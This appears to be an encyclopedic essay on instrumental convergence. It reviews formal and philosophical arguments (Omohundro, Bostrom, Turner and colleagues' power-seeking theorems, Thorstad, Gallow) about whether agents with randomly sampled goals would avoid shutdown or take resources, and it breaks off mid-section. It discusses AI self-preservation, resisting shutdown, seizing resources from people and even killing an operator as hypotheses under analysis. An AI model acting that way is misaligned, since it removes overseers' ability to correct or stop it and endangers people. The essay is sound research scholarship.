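# Instrumental convergence for goals sampled from all possible utility functions

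## The claim, and what it means to sample a goal at random

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. An agent values a final goal for its own sake, and values a means only because it helps achieve a final goal. The standard examples of convergent means are staying alive and gathering resources. The claim comes up mostly in debates about whether advanced AI could endanger people, because if it is true, we can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

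Suppose we know only that a machine has some goal. An operator is about to switch it off, and the machine can either let this happen or keep running. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will keep running, because it can't make any once it is off. If its goal is to use as little electricity as possible, it will probably let the operator switch it off. It is easy to invent goals of both kinds, so a few examples tell us little about what proportion of the machine's possible goals favour staying on. To work out that proportion, we need a way of counting goals, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about how to count them.

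### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives". He meant tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers can in principle counteract them.

His reasoning is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), his conference talk on the paper. He starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Some of those actions are changes to its own software, and a good change benefits the system for the rest of its working life. A change that accidentally altered its goals would do harm for just as long, so the system has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and write them down as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system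 prefers.

A self-improving system also has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. An agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis can travel in circles forever, paying for every trip without ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro concludes that a self-improving system will behave more and more like the rational agent of economics, which maximises its expected utility.

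He shows how the drives follow with the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so actions that allow a shutdown have very low utility for it. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so the robot has reason to acquire them too. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a robot which expects its operator to keep trying to shut it down has reason to kill the operator, because nothing in a pure chess utility function counts against killing.

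The argument relies heavily on the chess example, in which the utility function counts games won, so being off is worth nothing. Under an unknown goal, the outcome in which the machine is off could rank anywhere. Omohundro (2016) later put the argument as a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if you want to play good chess, and being off means playing none, you should try not to be turned off. That is hard to dispute, but the step from chess to almost every goal is harder to justify. Omohundro supports it with examples and general considerations about resources rather than by counting goals.

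The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many different goals and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He listed five: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

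Bostrom attached more qualifications to this list than later summaries tend to keep. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by being around, but a program that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy. Keeping one's present goals makes it likelier that one will still be working towards them later. Even so, an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments, so that others will trust it in a bargain. Better reasoning and better tools both cost something, and an agent with access to good advice may not need to be clever itself. (His example is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to settle on.)

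He thought resource acquisition was a very broad case of instrumental convergence. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. But it would keep checking only if doing so had no relevant downside and it had no better option.

### Why an unknown goal becomes a random draw

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. A very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allowed for some weak constraints. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not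 stay intelligent for long.

If orthogonality is right, we can infer little about what a machine wants from its intelligence. Bostrom thought we might still be able to make predictions if we could trust the designers to have installed the goal they intended, or if the machine were a copy of a human brain and inherited human motives. Convergent means are supposed to help when neither condition holds and we know almost nothing about the goal.

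In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desires as a random sample from the space of all possible desires. He has good reason to do so, because a random draw at least stops us from choosing the examples ourselves. If we test the convergence claim on the few goals that come to mind, we are likely to pick goals that resemble our own, which is the habit the orthogonality thesis warns against.

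The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. It does not entail that goals are drawn at random, which requires a further claim about how likely each combination is. Every goal could be possible even if engineers nearly always produced the same few. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. He calls this concern fair but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

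So the draw is best read as a model of our ignorance. When a coin has landed under someone's hand, "fifty-fifty" describes what the onlookers know, since the result is already fixed. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says explicitly that his randomly generated utility functions are meant to capture this kind of ignorance. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, likewise treats convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agents and does not forecast what any laboratory will build.

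Ignorance about an agent's goal has to be expressed mathematically, and the way this is done matters. One common option is the maximum-entropy assumption, which here means giving each outcome or state a number drawn independently and uniformly from a fixed range. Arbital instead considers utility functions that can be written as short computer programs, between 20 and 1,000 bits long, which excludes most of the patternless goals that independent draws would produce.

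### What exactly gets drawn

Suppose a robot's errand can end in three ways: coffee on the desk, coffee on the carpet, or no coffee. Its utility function might assign these outcomes values of 10, −5 and 0.

A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If the robot carries on, it faces a lottery with an 80% chance of coffee on the desk and a 20% chance of coffee on the carpet. If the operator switches it off, the result is certain to be no coffee, which also counts as a lottery.

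The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For carrying on, this is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7,

against 0 for being off. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore carries on. Now suppose that it minds stains much more, and that coffee on the carpet is worth −50. Carrying on comes to 8 − 10 = −2, and the robot does better to let the operator switch it off. Nothing about the room or the probabilities has changed, only the goal. Sampling a goal at random means drawing those three utilities from some stated distribution and asking how often carrying on comes out ahead.

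In some of the work, the agent instead collects value over time. A reward function gives a number to each state of an environment, and the agent adds up or averages these numbers as time passes. For example, the robot might earn one point for every minute that a full cup stands on the desk.

The environment is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For example, a robot's MDP might have the states "kitchen", "desk" and "off". Walking from the kitchen gets the robot to the desk nine times in ten, regardless of how it reached the kitchen, and once it is off, every action leaves it off. A random goal is a random reward function, which assigns a randomly drawn number to each state.

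Both set-ups assume an agent that is very good at maximising something. Omohundro thought that competition and self-improvement would push capable systems towards this, because inconsistent agents lose resources for nothing. Tarsney makes the same assumption but is sceptical of such arguments for it. It is probably best to treat expected-utility maximisation as a stipulation about what instrumental rationality is, which puts no limit on which outcomes the agent prefers.

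### Useful to have, or rational to pursue

Bostrom claims that certain things would be useful to an agent if it had them, "implying" that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow argues that this is a bad inference. He says that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what pursuing it would require, the risks involved, and what else the agent could be doing.

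Arbital makes much the same point with a plane ticket. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a ticket beats staying at home, but that doesn't mean you should buy it when someone else is selling one for $400. A convergent means has to beat the best alternative, not just inaction. According to Arbital, resource acquisition passes this test if we describe it broadly, since the plan that yields the most paperclips probably acquires more matter or energy. A narrower strategy, such as mining with pickaxes, could easily fail.

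One reply to Gallow is that drawbacks that deter a human would hardly matter to a superintelligence. Bostrom's discussion of space somewhat supports this reply. Once an agent can build self-replicating probes, a single successful launch could start the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources had little value.

Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia's costs will be low is already assuming something about her desires. Two kinds of cost seem worth separating.

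Better engineering may reduce the matter and energy needed to build a probe. But we can't assume that an agent with a randomly drawn goal won't mind what expansion does to the universe along the way.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction and also considers how far an agent would go to gain power. He writes that money is useful for many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that they would pursue some. The bank example relies on human values, which an agent with a random goal has no particular reason to share. Such an agent may well value other things, stranger than what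 we value, that make seizing power either less attractive or more so.

### How strong is "tends to"?

Even the claim about pursuit can mean several things, depending on how often agents with random goals have to choose the means in question.

The strictest reading of the claim requires certainty. Tarsney calls a ranking of situations absolutely convergent if a random agent, given a choice between two of them, picks the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Some goals may be exceptions, but together they must have probability zero. Few people mean anything this strong when they talk about convergence in general. Arbital describes convergence as a claim about the great majority of goals and suggests an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90%.

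A weaker reading is that the agent is more likely than not to choose the means. Gallow also considers a still weaker one, that an agent with *n* options chooses a given option with probability above 1/*n*, the figure we would expect if the random goal favoured no option over another. With four options the benchmark is 25%, so an option that random agents choose 30% of the time passes, although 70% of them do something else.

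When there are only two options, 1/*n* is one half and the two weaker readings coincide, so it is easy to read too much into results about a choice between shutdown and carrying on. With ten options, if agents choose a means 15% of the time, it is convergent in Gallow's minimal sense. A 15% chance could be alarming if the option were dangerous enough, but it would not make that option the "default", which is the word Bostrom used in 2014 when he suggested that machine superintelligence would end in existential catastrophe.

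Formal results differ on how much of the thesis they support. Alexander Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Gallow finds that random desires favour only one of the five means on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and another towards acts that allow more choices later. Tarsney defends power as a convergent means but shows that we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goal.

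## The case that most reward functions favour keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for convergent means in prose. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) were the first to try to prove part of that argument, using a mathematical model of an agent that gathers resources. They didn't count goals, so their theorems don't establish what proportion of goals favour gathering resources.

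### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. Extra resources make more actions available, and some actions yield more resources than they use up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resource" broadly, to include technology as well as matter and energy. Each region's final state has a utility for the agent, and the agent follows a plan that maximizes the sum of these utilities.

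Suppose the state of some region makes no difference to the agent's utility, but the agent can carry out a project there that returns everything it puts in and more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent's best plan leaves enough resources idle to start the project, starting it does no harm by the agent's standards, so at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This result is weak because another optimal plan may leave the region alone. But if the extracted resources also let the agent reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts some.

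A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility, every optimal plan still extracts something from the region.

The paper illustrates this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s and may value them more in some regions than in others. It can burn any bit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently destroys the bit, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1, 0, 1, and the agent places no value on 1s there. Another region reads 0, 0, 0, and each 1 there is worth one point. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can get one point by burning one bit in the other region and flipping another. If it burns the people's three bits instead, it can flip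 all three 0s and get three points.

Now suppose each 1 in the people's region is worth 0.6 points. The best plan scores 3.2 points by keeping both of their 1s and burning the 0 between them, so caring about the region protects only part of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that for any positive weight, an optimal agent leaves at most one 0 in the region and sets the other bits to 1 or burns them. They expect the people there to be unhappy with the result, because what people want is complicated and has little to do with what the agent wants.

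They also use the model to answer those who think a powerful AI would leave humanity alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. The agent can take that energy and ours too. It would spare ours only if taking it used more resources than it gained, and it would trade with us only as long as trade gained it more than force would.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds little of this surprising. He compares it to grinding up coffee beans every morning with no concern for their welfare, and says we already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat it well. He adds that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight for the region where people live. If the designers chose a high weight, the agent would move resources into that region from elsewhere. One could reply that the agent would use those resources to fill the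 region with 1s, whether or not people wanted them, so the designers would have to get more than the weight right.

The model has a different gap for random goals. If we draw a utility for each state in a region independently from a continuous range, the chance that they are all equal is zero, so a random agent is practically never indifferent to the region. The theorem about partial concern can still apply, but only when the gain elsewhere is large enough, and we can't work out how often that happens because the model has no probability distribution over goals.

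The paper acknowledges that its model also handles self-preservation badly. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing that happens in a region can destroy it. The model can only imitate death, using added states after which the agent's actions have no effect.

### Describing a plan by where it leads

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) take a Markov decision process without a reward function and ask how often each action is optimal as the reward function varies. They do not use a separate notion of resources.

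Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to "off", where the robot stays for good. The other leads to a hallway with doors to a kitchen, a study and a workshop. The robot has to enter one of these rooms and can then stay there for good.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. How much a policy earns depends on the discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. A reward *t* steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

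Turner and colleagues summarise each policy by its visit distribution, which gives the expected number of visits to each state, counting later visits for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to "off" makes one visit to the fork and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to "off". A robot that settles in the kitchen makes one visit to the fork, 0.9 discounted visits to the hallway and 8.1 to the kitchen.

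To find a policy's value, we multiply the visits to each state by its reward and add the results. Say the rewards are 0.7 for "off", 0.2 for the hallway, 0.8 for the kitchen, and less than 0.8 for the other rooms. We can leave out the fork, which counts the same either way. With γ = 0.9, going to "off" earns 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, while settling in the kitchen earns 0.9 × 0.2 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.66, so the robot should carry on. If the robot is less patient, with γ = 0.5, the same rewards give 0.7 for "off" and 0.5 for the kitchen, so it should switch off.

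Drawing a goal at random sets the rewards without changing the visit distributions. An action's optimality probability is the chance that the action is optimal for the reward function drawn.

Suppose we draw every state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, and the robot is so patient that only the state where it ends up matters. Going to "off" is then optimal only if "off" has the highest reward of the four states where the robot can stay. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4 and entering the hallway with probability 3/4. We can therefore predict that the robot will probably enter the hallway, but not which room it will choose, because each room is only as likely to be best as "off" is.

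A robot with γ = 0 counts only the reward at the next step. It compares the reward for "off" with the reward for the hallway, and each is equally likely to be higher. Carrying on therefore has an advantage only if the robot gives weight to later rewards.

### POWER, and the best of several draws

Turner and colleagues also argue that the hallway gives the robot more power. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over goals. For each reward function R, let V(s, γ) be the value of the best policy that starts in state s. The average of V over all the drawn reward functions is a rough measure of power, but it has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't change, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To correct for both,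 they subtract R(s) and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s, γ) − R(s)).

In the "off" state, the robot collects the same reward at every step, so the formula reduces to the average of that reward. In the hallway, it reduces to the average of the highest reward among the three rooms.

We need a distribution to calculate numbers, so we use the maximum-entropy assumption, with rewards between 0 and 1. Drawing *n* rewards is then like placing *n* points at random on a line from 0 to 1. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The highest point is one piece short of the end, so its average position is *n*/(*n* + 1). The expected highest reward is therefore 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two, and 3/4 for three.

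So "off" has a POWER of 1/2 and the hallway has a POWER of 3/4. If someone locked the workshop, the hallway's POWER would fall to 2/3.

The same arithmetic gives the optimality probability of shutdown. A uniform draw exceeds a given number *x* with probability 1 − *x*, and for a very patient robot the number that "off" has to exceed is the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. That leaves 1/4, as before. For a less patient robot, the reward in the hallway matters as well. "Off" is optimal when its reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the hallway's reward plus γ times the best room's, and the probability of this is

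1 − ((1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4) = 1/2 − γ/4.

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.275. With *n* rooms instead of three, shutdown is optimal for a very patient robot with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so it takes nine rooms for the probability that staying on is optimal to reach 90%, which Arbital suggested as a threshold for convergence.

Turner and colleagues define POWER-seeking as a comparison between actions, in which one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. At the fork, a very patient robot can reach all four resting places and has a POWER of 4/5. Entering the hallway seeks POWER compared with going to "off", but it leaves the robot with less POWER than it had at the fork.

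They also prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, large losses of POWER come only from steps that it can't quickly undo, and being switched off is usually one of them.

### What "most reward functions" means

All these figures assume that every state's reward comes from the same distribution. Under a distribution that rewards only "off", shutdown would have an optimality probability of 1, and "off" would also have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues counted permutations to get a result that didn't depend on the choice of distribution.

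The orbit of a reward function is the set of all the reward functions we can make from it by reassigning its values among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, list a complete orbit for a simplified choice in the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, or can survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes:

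| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two cases out of six. The count would be the same with 1,000, 1 and −3, or any other three different numbers, because only their order matters. So we don't have to assume anything about how the values are spread. At the fork there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four resting places, and "off" has the highest reward in six of them.

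The count assumes that every permutation has equal weight. Turner and colleagues compare it to an election in which each member of the orbit has one vote. They acknowledge in a footnote that, in practice, people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

In this argument, one action does at least as well as another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit (the set of all permutations of a reward function), at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in that a tie is enough. If two branches of a fork were exactly alike, each would do at least as well as the other for most reward functions. The definition is also much stronger, because the condition has to hold in every orbit. Even for a reward function that somebody designed with great care, the permutations that strictly favour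 the second action never outnumber those that strictly favour the first.

The definition also applies to beliefs about the reward function. If someone's probability distribution makes shutdown more likely to be optimal than carrying on, then among the versions we get by relabelling the states, at least as many make shutdown less likely to be optimal as make it more likely. A distribution that treats all states alike doesn't change when we relabel them, so it makes carrying on at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown.

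Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million suitable symmetries creates a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli proved that it can, in a theorem that also covers many decision-makers that aren't optimal. Suppose we can match each member of an orbit that favours the smaller set of outcomes with *n* members that favour the larger set, never using the same one twice. Then at least *n* times as many members favour the larger set as the smaller. This gives odds of 2 to 1 in the table and 3 to 1 at the fork.

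Thorstad objects that we can't infer much about a particular agent from this, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmailing and murdering her to his options, a large majority of permutations favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

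This counts against reading the share of an orbit as a probability, though it doesn't affect the theorems. If we know nothing about which state has which reward, it is natural to weight the permutations equally. We have less reason to do so once we know something about how the agent came to have its goal. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

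### The general theorems

The fork is easy to analyse because each option is a place where the agent stays. Turner and colleagues' main results extend the counting to agents that can move in more complicated ways.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state. Suppose the robot has to choose between two wings of a building, each with an entrance and two connected rooms. In the right wing it can stay in either room, but in the left wing it can stay in only one and has to leave the other at the next step. Every plan for the left wing has a counterpart in the right wing, found by swapping the names of corresponding rooms. The right wing also allows a plan with no counterpart, which is to stay in the room that the robot would have to leave in the left wing.

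Swapping the rewards of corresponding places turns any reward function that makes the left wing strictly better into one that makes the right wing strictly better, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So no orbit can contain more functions that favour the left wing than functions that favour the right.

In general, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the action with more options tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER, in the sense of "most" above. This holds at every discount rate. The claim about optimality requires that the agent have no other way to reach either set of options. The claim about POWER requires that the agent be unable to return to its starting point after taking the more restrictive action.

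Keeping options open can be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because it can do strictly less once the vase is broken.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the fork between "off" and the hallway. The robot reaches "off" in one step and a room in two, so no relabelling turns one plan into the other. Theorem 6.13 covers cases like this, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A short delay makes no difference to such an agent, because its average reward depends only on how it divides its time in the long run, such as staying in the kitchen or alternating for ever between two rooms. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither set shares any states with the other patterns that could be optimal. Then, for most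 reward functions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent could also settle somewhere else, then doing so is average-optimal for most reward functions. This restricts only where the agent ends up, so a robot may still pass through the middle of a room without settling there. But it can never leave the "off" state, so a robot that is going to end up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether.

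Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the full game of Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on meeting a ghost. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so the reward function could be anything. Suppose a ghost is directly to the player's left. Going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach, so for most reward functions it is average-optimal not to go left.

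In this version of the game, the "game over" screen shows the board as it was when the player died, so dying later, somewhere else in the maze, counts as a different outcome. By not going left, the player keeps those later deaths open as options. We can conclude only that most reward functions favour avoiding this death now. A player with a random goal might still head for another ghost because it prefers the final screen that would result. The count depends on how finely the model divides up what happens after death or shutdown. Thorstad uses this in an objection that replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland.

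### What remains unproved

Optimal policies need not seek POWER, even though POWER is the ability to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often as the first.

A simple layout with these numbers has a lookout and a junction. The agent can go north to the lookout, then stay there for good or walk on to the junction. It can also go north-east, straight to the junction. From the junction it can go to a lake or a cave and stay there for good. The lookout leaves three resting places open and the junction two, which gives the 3/4 and the 2/3 for a very patient agent. But the lookout is the best place to stay for only a third of the reward functions. For the other two thirds, going through the lookout just delays the agent's arrival at the lake or the cave.

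The two measures differ here because both routes lead to some of the same places. When two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action with more options tends to be both POWER-seeking and average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

The theorems also concern optimal policies, which real systems rarely learn. One of your possible policies has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues make the same point formally with an environment that has an enormous number of actions. One branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of these can each be reached by only one action, which the agent has to find. The branch with three outcomes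 has more POWER, although an agent that is still learning could do more in the branch with two. They suggest a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

Turner and colleagues assume finite environments in which the agent always knows exactly which state it is in, which is not true of most real tasks. The symmetry conditions can also fail. If a door in the right wing sometimes jams and no door in the left wing does, the right wing no longer contains an exact copy of the left. They expect their main conclusions to hold without these assumptions, but left this to future work. The counting also depends on attaching rewards to states rather than to whole histories.

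For debates about dangerous AI, the largest gap concerns resources. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment, but they say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. The 2016 model includes resources that people could lose, but it doesn't count goals, so neither paper proves that most goals favour taking resources from other agents.

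Thorstad considers an argument from the theorems to the conjecture. An agent that wants to keep its options open might need resources to pursue them, and might want to stop people from using those resources to close options off. He replies, as in his point about bank robbery, that an agent can value its options without going to catastrophic lengths to keep them. He also points out that an agent can seek POWER to save the whales. Resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it is no reason to think that the AI would try.

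## The case that random desires support few of the classic drives

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for environments with certain symmetries, while Gallow asked what random goals favour in decisions of any kind.

### Desires about whole worlds

Gallow describes the goals of Sia, his imagined superintelligence, as desires about "worlds", each of which is a complete way that things could turn out, for all Sia knows. In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, his collected replies to readers of an early draft, he explains that a world covers all of history and every region of space. Sia can therefore have desires about worlds in which she dies early or never exists. Her desires are represented by a utility function D over whole histories, which gives each world W a number D(W) that is higher the better W satisfies her. Gallow assumes that the number of worlds is finite.

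He sets three main conditions on what we believe about these numbers. The numbers all have the same mean, μ, so we don't expect Sia to like any world more than another. Each number is as likely to lie a given distance above μ as the same distance below it. Finally, they are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

The maximum-entropy assumption meets these conditions, and so do many other distributions, including ones where one world's number can range from −1 to 1 and another's from −100 to 100. But the conditions exclude a distribution on which most worlds are nearly worthless to Sia and a few are wonderful, because such a distribution isn't symmetric around its mean.

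Gallow doesn't put a probability distribution on the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Some of his results hold for every decision, and others depend on which decision she faces.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Suppose A and B are two acts with different expected consequences. Proposition 1 is that infinitely many desires make A better than B, and infinitely many make B better than A. To prove it, we find a set of worlds that A makes more likely than B does. If Sia values every world in that set at *x* and every other world at a smaller number *y*, A has the higher expected utility. There are infinitely many ways to choose *x* and *y*. Swapping A and B proves the other half.

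An act may be able to beat each of its rivals individually but not all of them at once. Suppose Sia can bring about any world she chooses with certainty, or take one uncertain act that could lead to any of them. If there are three worlds, worth 9, 4 and 2 to her, and the uncertain act makes them equally likely, its expected value is 5. That beats the certain acts that lead to 4 and 2. But an average can't exceed the highest number in it, so one of the certain acts is always at least as good.

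Gallow calls this a small-world decision, because more than one of Sia's acts could lead to the same world. The description of a small world leaves out which act she chose. In a grand-world decision, every world's description includes her act, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Sia might then choose the uncertain act because she prefers not to know what the future holds.

Proposition 2 is that for any act in a grand-world decision, there are infinitely many desires that would make that act the single best one. Suppose Sia values every world in which she performs the act at *x*, and every other world at a smaller *y*. The act is then worth *x*, and every alternative is worth *y*.

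Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents can care about what they do as well as what comes of it. Suppose Sia wants above all to calculate digits of π, and is considering taking a break to repurpose the atoms of humanity. Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule out in advance that she would rather not interrupt the calculation. But this choice of model matters a lot, because the desires in the proof of Proposition 2 amount to wanting to perform an act for its own sake. If random goals include such desires for every act, instrumental reasons will have less influence on what Sia does.

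### Any two acts come out even

Instrumental convergence is a claim about how often desires favour an act, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't count against it. Proposition 3 is about this frequency. For any two acts A and B, randomly sampled desires are as likely to make A better than B as the reverse, in both small worlds and grand worlds.

Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, a standard tool for adding up random quantities, but the underlying idea is that every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image. Take the coffee robot from earlier, whose utilities of 10, −5 and 0 made carrying on worth 7 and being off worth 0. If μ is 0, the mirror image of these desires has the values −10, 5 and 0. Carrying on is now worth

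0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7,

so the robot prefers being off by the same margin by which it used to prefer carrying on. Symmetry and independence make the two sets of desires equally likely, and we can pair off all the others in the same way.

If Sia faces a single choice between resisting shutdown and allowing it, with nothing to decide afterwards, her desires are equally likely to favor either. With more options, an act is best only if it is better than every alternative, and it is better than any given alternative only half the time. So no act in a one-off decision can be the single best one for more than half of Sia's possible desires. If convergence means that random agents are more likely than not to choose some means, it doesn't occur in one-off decisions.

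### Acts that leave less to chance

One act can still be best more often than another when the agent has three or more acts to choose from. To show this, Gallow makes the stronger assumption that every D(W) comes independently from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the values spread around the mean.

We expect every act to be worth μ to Sia, but some acts are more likely than others to be worth much more or much less. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is that world's utility, which could easily be far from μ. If it could lead to any of 100 worlds, its expected utility is an average of 100 independent utilities, and the high ones will mostly cancel out the low ones.

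Gallow measures this by the magnitude of the act's probability distribution over worlds, which he writes ‖P_A‖. We square the probability of each world, add up the squares and take the square root. An act with a certain outcome has a magnitude of 1. Four equally likely worlds give

√(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2,

and 100 equally likely worlds give 1/10. The standard deviation of the act's expected utility is σ times its magnitude. Gallow says that an act with a larger magnitude "leaves less up to chance".

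According to Proposition 4, the less an act leaves to chance in a grand-world decision, the more likely it is to be best. Acts with widely spread expected utilities are more likely to be either the best or the worst available, but Sia's choice depends only on which act is best.

Suppose one of three acts has a certain outcome, and each of the others could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. The certain act is then best about 40% of the time, and the others about 30% each. In Gallow's own illustration, three acts with different spreads are best 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. These figures aren't far from the 33% expected if spread made no difference. With only two acts, spread makes no difference, because each act has a 50% chance of being best (Proposition 3).

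Gallow's written proof has a small gap. He argues that a larger magnitude improves an act's chance of beating its rivals whatever value we draw for it, but extra spread lowers a below-average value further. The proposition still holds for three or more acts, because below-average acts were unlikely to be best anyway, and the gains above the mean outweigh the losses below it.

This bias doesn't obviously favour the classic drives. Gallow thinks cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, since Sia can't know what she will choose once she is cleverer. The results of new technology can also be hard to predict. If Sia is very disruptive, even protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it.

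### A minimum chance for every act

By Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best one under randomly sampled desires. That minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

To be best, an act has to beat *n* − 1 rivals, and it beats each one half the time. If these outcomes were independent, it would beat them all with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. But an act that has beaten one rival probably has a high expected utility, so it is at least as likely as before to beat the next.

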